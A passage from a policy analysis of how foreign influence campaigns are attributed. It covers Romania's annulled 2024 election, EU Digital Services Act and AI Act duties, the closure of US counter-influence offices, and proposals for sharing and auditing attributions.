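Romania's Constitutional Court took the most drastic measure in the table when it annulled the 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round on 24 November with 23% of the vote. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence reports on the campaign. According to these, about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, and one TikTok user had paid others $381,000 in a month to promote Georgescu. The intelligence agencies also compared a campaign that used paid influencers to one that Russia had run in Ukraine. The court ruled on 6 December, when Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the run-off.

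Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election over breaches of electoral law, without naming Russia as the culprit. The breaches included hidden online promotion of Călin Georgescu and undeclared campaign money, since he had reported spending nothing. A court can therefore annul an election without naming a sponsor, but it has to judge whether the breaches distorted the result. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place, so the promotion would have had to win him roughly that many votes to put him in the run-off, and nobody has shown that it did.

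Two weeks after the ruling, the Romanian news outlet Snoop reported that tax inspectors had traced the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a governing party with its own candidate. The party had hired an agency to pay influencers to describe a good president without naming a candidate. Comments under the videos then promoted Georgescu, and the agency said somebody had hijacked its campaign. The resemblance to the Russian campaign was weak evidence, because any marketing agency can give influencers a common script.

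Snoop's finding doesn't explain the 25,000 accounts or the $381,000. Investigators traced the money to a Romanian businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, whom prosecutors detained in March 2025 on suspicion of corrupting voters. The 25,000 accounts are in dispute. In February 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee said in a report that TikTok had told the European Commission it had found no coordinated network of that size working for Georgescu. TikTok was defending itself against the Commission at the time, and the Republicans oppose the law the Commission was enforcing, so neither is a neutral source.

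The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025. That September, prosecutors indicted Georgescu and 21 others, including the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra, over an alleged plan to cause violence after the annulment. Georgescu denies wrongdoing. The case concerns events after the vote, so even a conviction would not establish who paid for the TikTok campaign.

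The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, concluded in January 2025 that courts should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone, because nobody can verify it. Snoop's report supports that advice, because a hearing at which the agency and the party had to testify might have corrected the intelligence before the ruling instead of after it.

### What European law requires

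The EU's Digital Services Act mostly regulates how platforms manage risk, so regulators can apply it without identifying who ran a campaign. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their services could harm elections and public debate. They must consider fake accounts and automated manipulation in this assessment, and take reasonable steps against the risks they find. An independent auditor checks their compliance each year, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

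On 17 December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of the Romanian election. To rule against TikTok, it has to show that the company's precautions were inadequate, but not who paid the influencers.

The DSA also lets outsiders check some of what platforms know. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request a platform's internal data. Another provision covers public data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to it. The right to internal data covers research on risks in the EU, so a study of the Romanian election should qualify, while a study of accounts posing as Americans to complain about electricity bills probably would not. Legislators also designed the right for platforms and search engines, and it is a poor fit for a chatbot's private logs, which held the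 best evidence in the Bandwagon case.

The EU's AI Act adds labelling duties, which started to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers must mark AI output so that software can recognise it, although those with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Anyone who professionally publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

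A covert operator will presumably ignore the duty to disclose. If staff check each article before publishing it, the operator might even claim the exemption for human review. Marking by the provider is more promising because it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, but it is subject to the same limits as watermarks on short comments and open-weight models.

### The American offices that closed

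In the United States, the government has dismantled much of its capacity to attribute foreign influence operations.

| Office | What it did | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Tracked and exposed foreign propaganda | Congress let its mandate lapse in December 2024, and the department closed its successor in April 2025 |
| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Investigated operations and warned platforms | The attorney general disbanded it in February 2025 |
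| Election misinformation staff, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Helped election officials respond to false claims | The agency put them on leave in February 2025 |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Coordinated the intelligence agencies' assessments | The director announced in August 2025 that she would cut it and move its core functions elsewhere |

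The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work for foreign clients to register. The attorney general's order of February 2025 also limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Cotton complained in his letter that the Justice Department had charged nobody in the network he described. Possible reasons include the department's policy and a lack of evidence.

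Supporters of the closures argue that these offices helped censor Americans by passing posts to platforms. DiResta disputes this for the Global Engagement Center. She helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a research group that received the centre's tips during the 2020 election. By her count there were 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media, and her group thought nine were worth passing on. She writes that none included a removal request and that the platforms ignored some of them. She has an obvious stake in the matter, but the documents are public, so readers can check her count. It is still reasonable to worry about pressure, because a company may treat a government's tip as an instruction even when it is only information.

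Some of the work has since resumed. DiResta reports that a State Department contractor has advertised for researchers to map networks of fake accounts and analyse foreign propaganda. But much of the public evidence in the data-centre dispute came from companies with products to sell or projects to build. The House committee asked the FBI for a briefing on Chinese influence 16 months after the task force that would presumably have prepared it was disbanded.

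### Sharing indicators

The simplest proposal is for platforms and model providers to exchange indicators routinely, instead of relying on occasional tips. DiResta reports that after X largely withdrew from the industry's information-sharing, her team found dozens of accounts active on X that Meta had already identified, including 81 linked to China. In the Bandwagon case, nearly three months passed between OpenAI's report and X's announcement.

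A shared list can also spread mistakes. Suppose a company circulates 100 account names, five of which belong to genuine users, and four other companies remove every match without checking. Five people then lose their accounts on up to five services, and an outside observer sees five companies that appear to agree. Each recipient should check an indicator against its own data before acting on it, and record where the indicator came from so that nobody later counts it as a separate finding.

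Privacy limits what companies can share. People tell chatbots about their health, work and marriages, and a provider that routinely passed on conversations would expose far more innocent customers than operators. Providers can share domains, account names and the text of suspicious posts with less intrusion. But the prompts often contain the best evidence of who is behind an operation, so some of that evidence has to stay with the provider unless a court orders its release.

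### Auditing attributions

Twitter used to let outsiders examine its findings. In October 2022 it gave researchers the posts of six networks aimed at the American midterm elections, three of which it had connected to China and three to Iran. DiResta's team found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets (84%) had no likes. The team could also test Twitter's attribution against activity on other platforms. X hasn't explained what the other 199,800 accounts in its farm were doing, so outsiders can't tell whether the posts about data centres were a campaign or a small part of a spam business.

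An audit could go further and let an independent examiner read the private logs under a duty of confidentiality. The auditor should choose the cases at random and include those the company decided not to publish, because otherwise the company would submit its best work. If the auditor checked 30 attributions and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, since at that rate a sample of 30 would contain no errors about 4% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without an error, and companies publish far fewer than that in a year. An audit would therefore catch a careless company but could not guarantee that any single attribution was correct. It would also do little to identify sponsors, because the auditor would see only what the company sees.

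Published standards of evidence would be easier to introduce. A company could commit to stating its confidence separately for the accounts, the operator and the sponsor, and to reporting the number of accounts and posts and their reach. OpenAI's write-up of Bandwagon would meet these standards fairly well. It separated the operator from the clients and described the impact frankly, but it didn't say how many accounts OpenAI had banned or how many posts it had matched. It gave a Breakout Scale rating only for the other campaign in the same report, "Tech and Tariffs".

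Standards could also require companies to speak up about attributions they believe to be wrong, which Twitter failed to do over Hamilton 68.

### Citizens mistaken for foreign agents

Even accurate reports can harm people who have nothing to do with an operation. In *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), the security firm Alethea counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026, about four a day. It also found stories invented by the Russian operation Storm-1516, but they were about a data centre in Armenia. Alethea stressed that American opposition to data centres was real.

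Richards objects that most of the American material was true and originally came from American journalists. A Reuters story about electricity prices remains just as accurate when Chinese state media repeat it, and residents who read it in Reuters have not fallen for propaganda. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact and that suggesting otherwise "would be dishonest". Yet it also warned of stalled permits and radicalised opposition if the activity continued, and it sells its services to companies worried about these outcomes.

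*Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (Roth, 2026) argues that critics of AI may censor themselves for fear of being called foreign agents. This self-censorship would be hard to measure, because people who stay silent leave no record. Some harms are visible, though. Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* reports that the publisher of the Southern Maryland Chronicle had to deny any connection with the fake accounts that had shared one of his website's articles. NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*, which covers a congressional investigation, points out that contesting official action can be expensive for such groups even if they win in court.

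An investigator who suspects that a foreign government is paying a local group can look for the payment in bank records or tax filings. The group's opinions don't help, because 61% of the country may share them.
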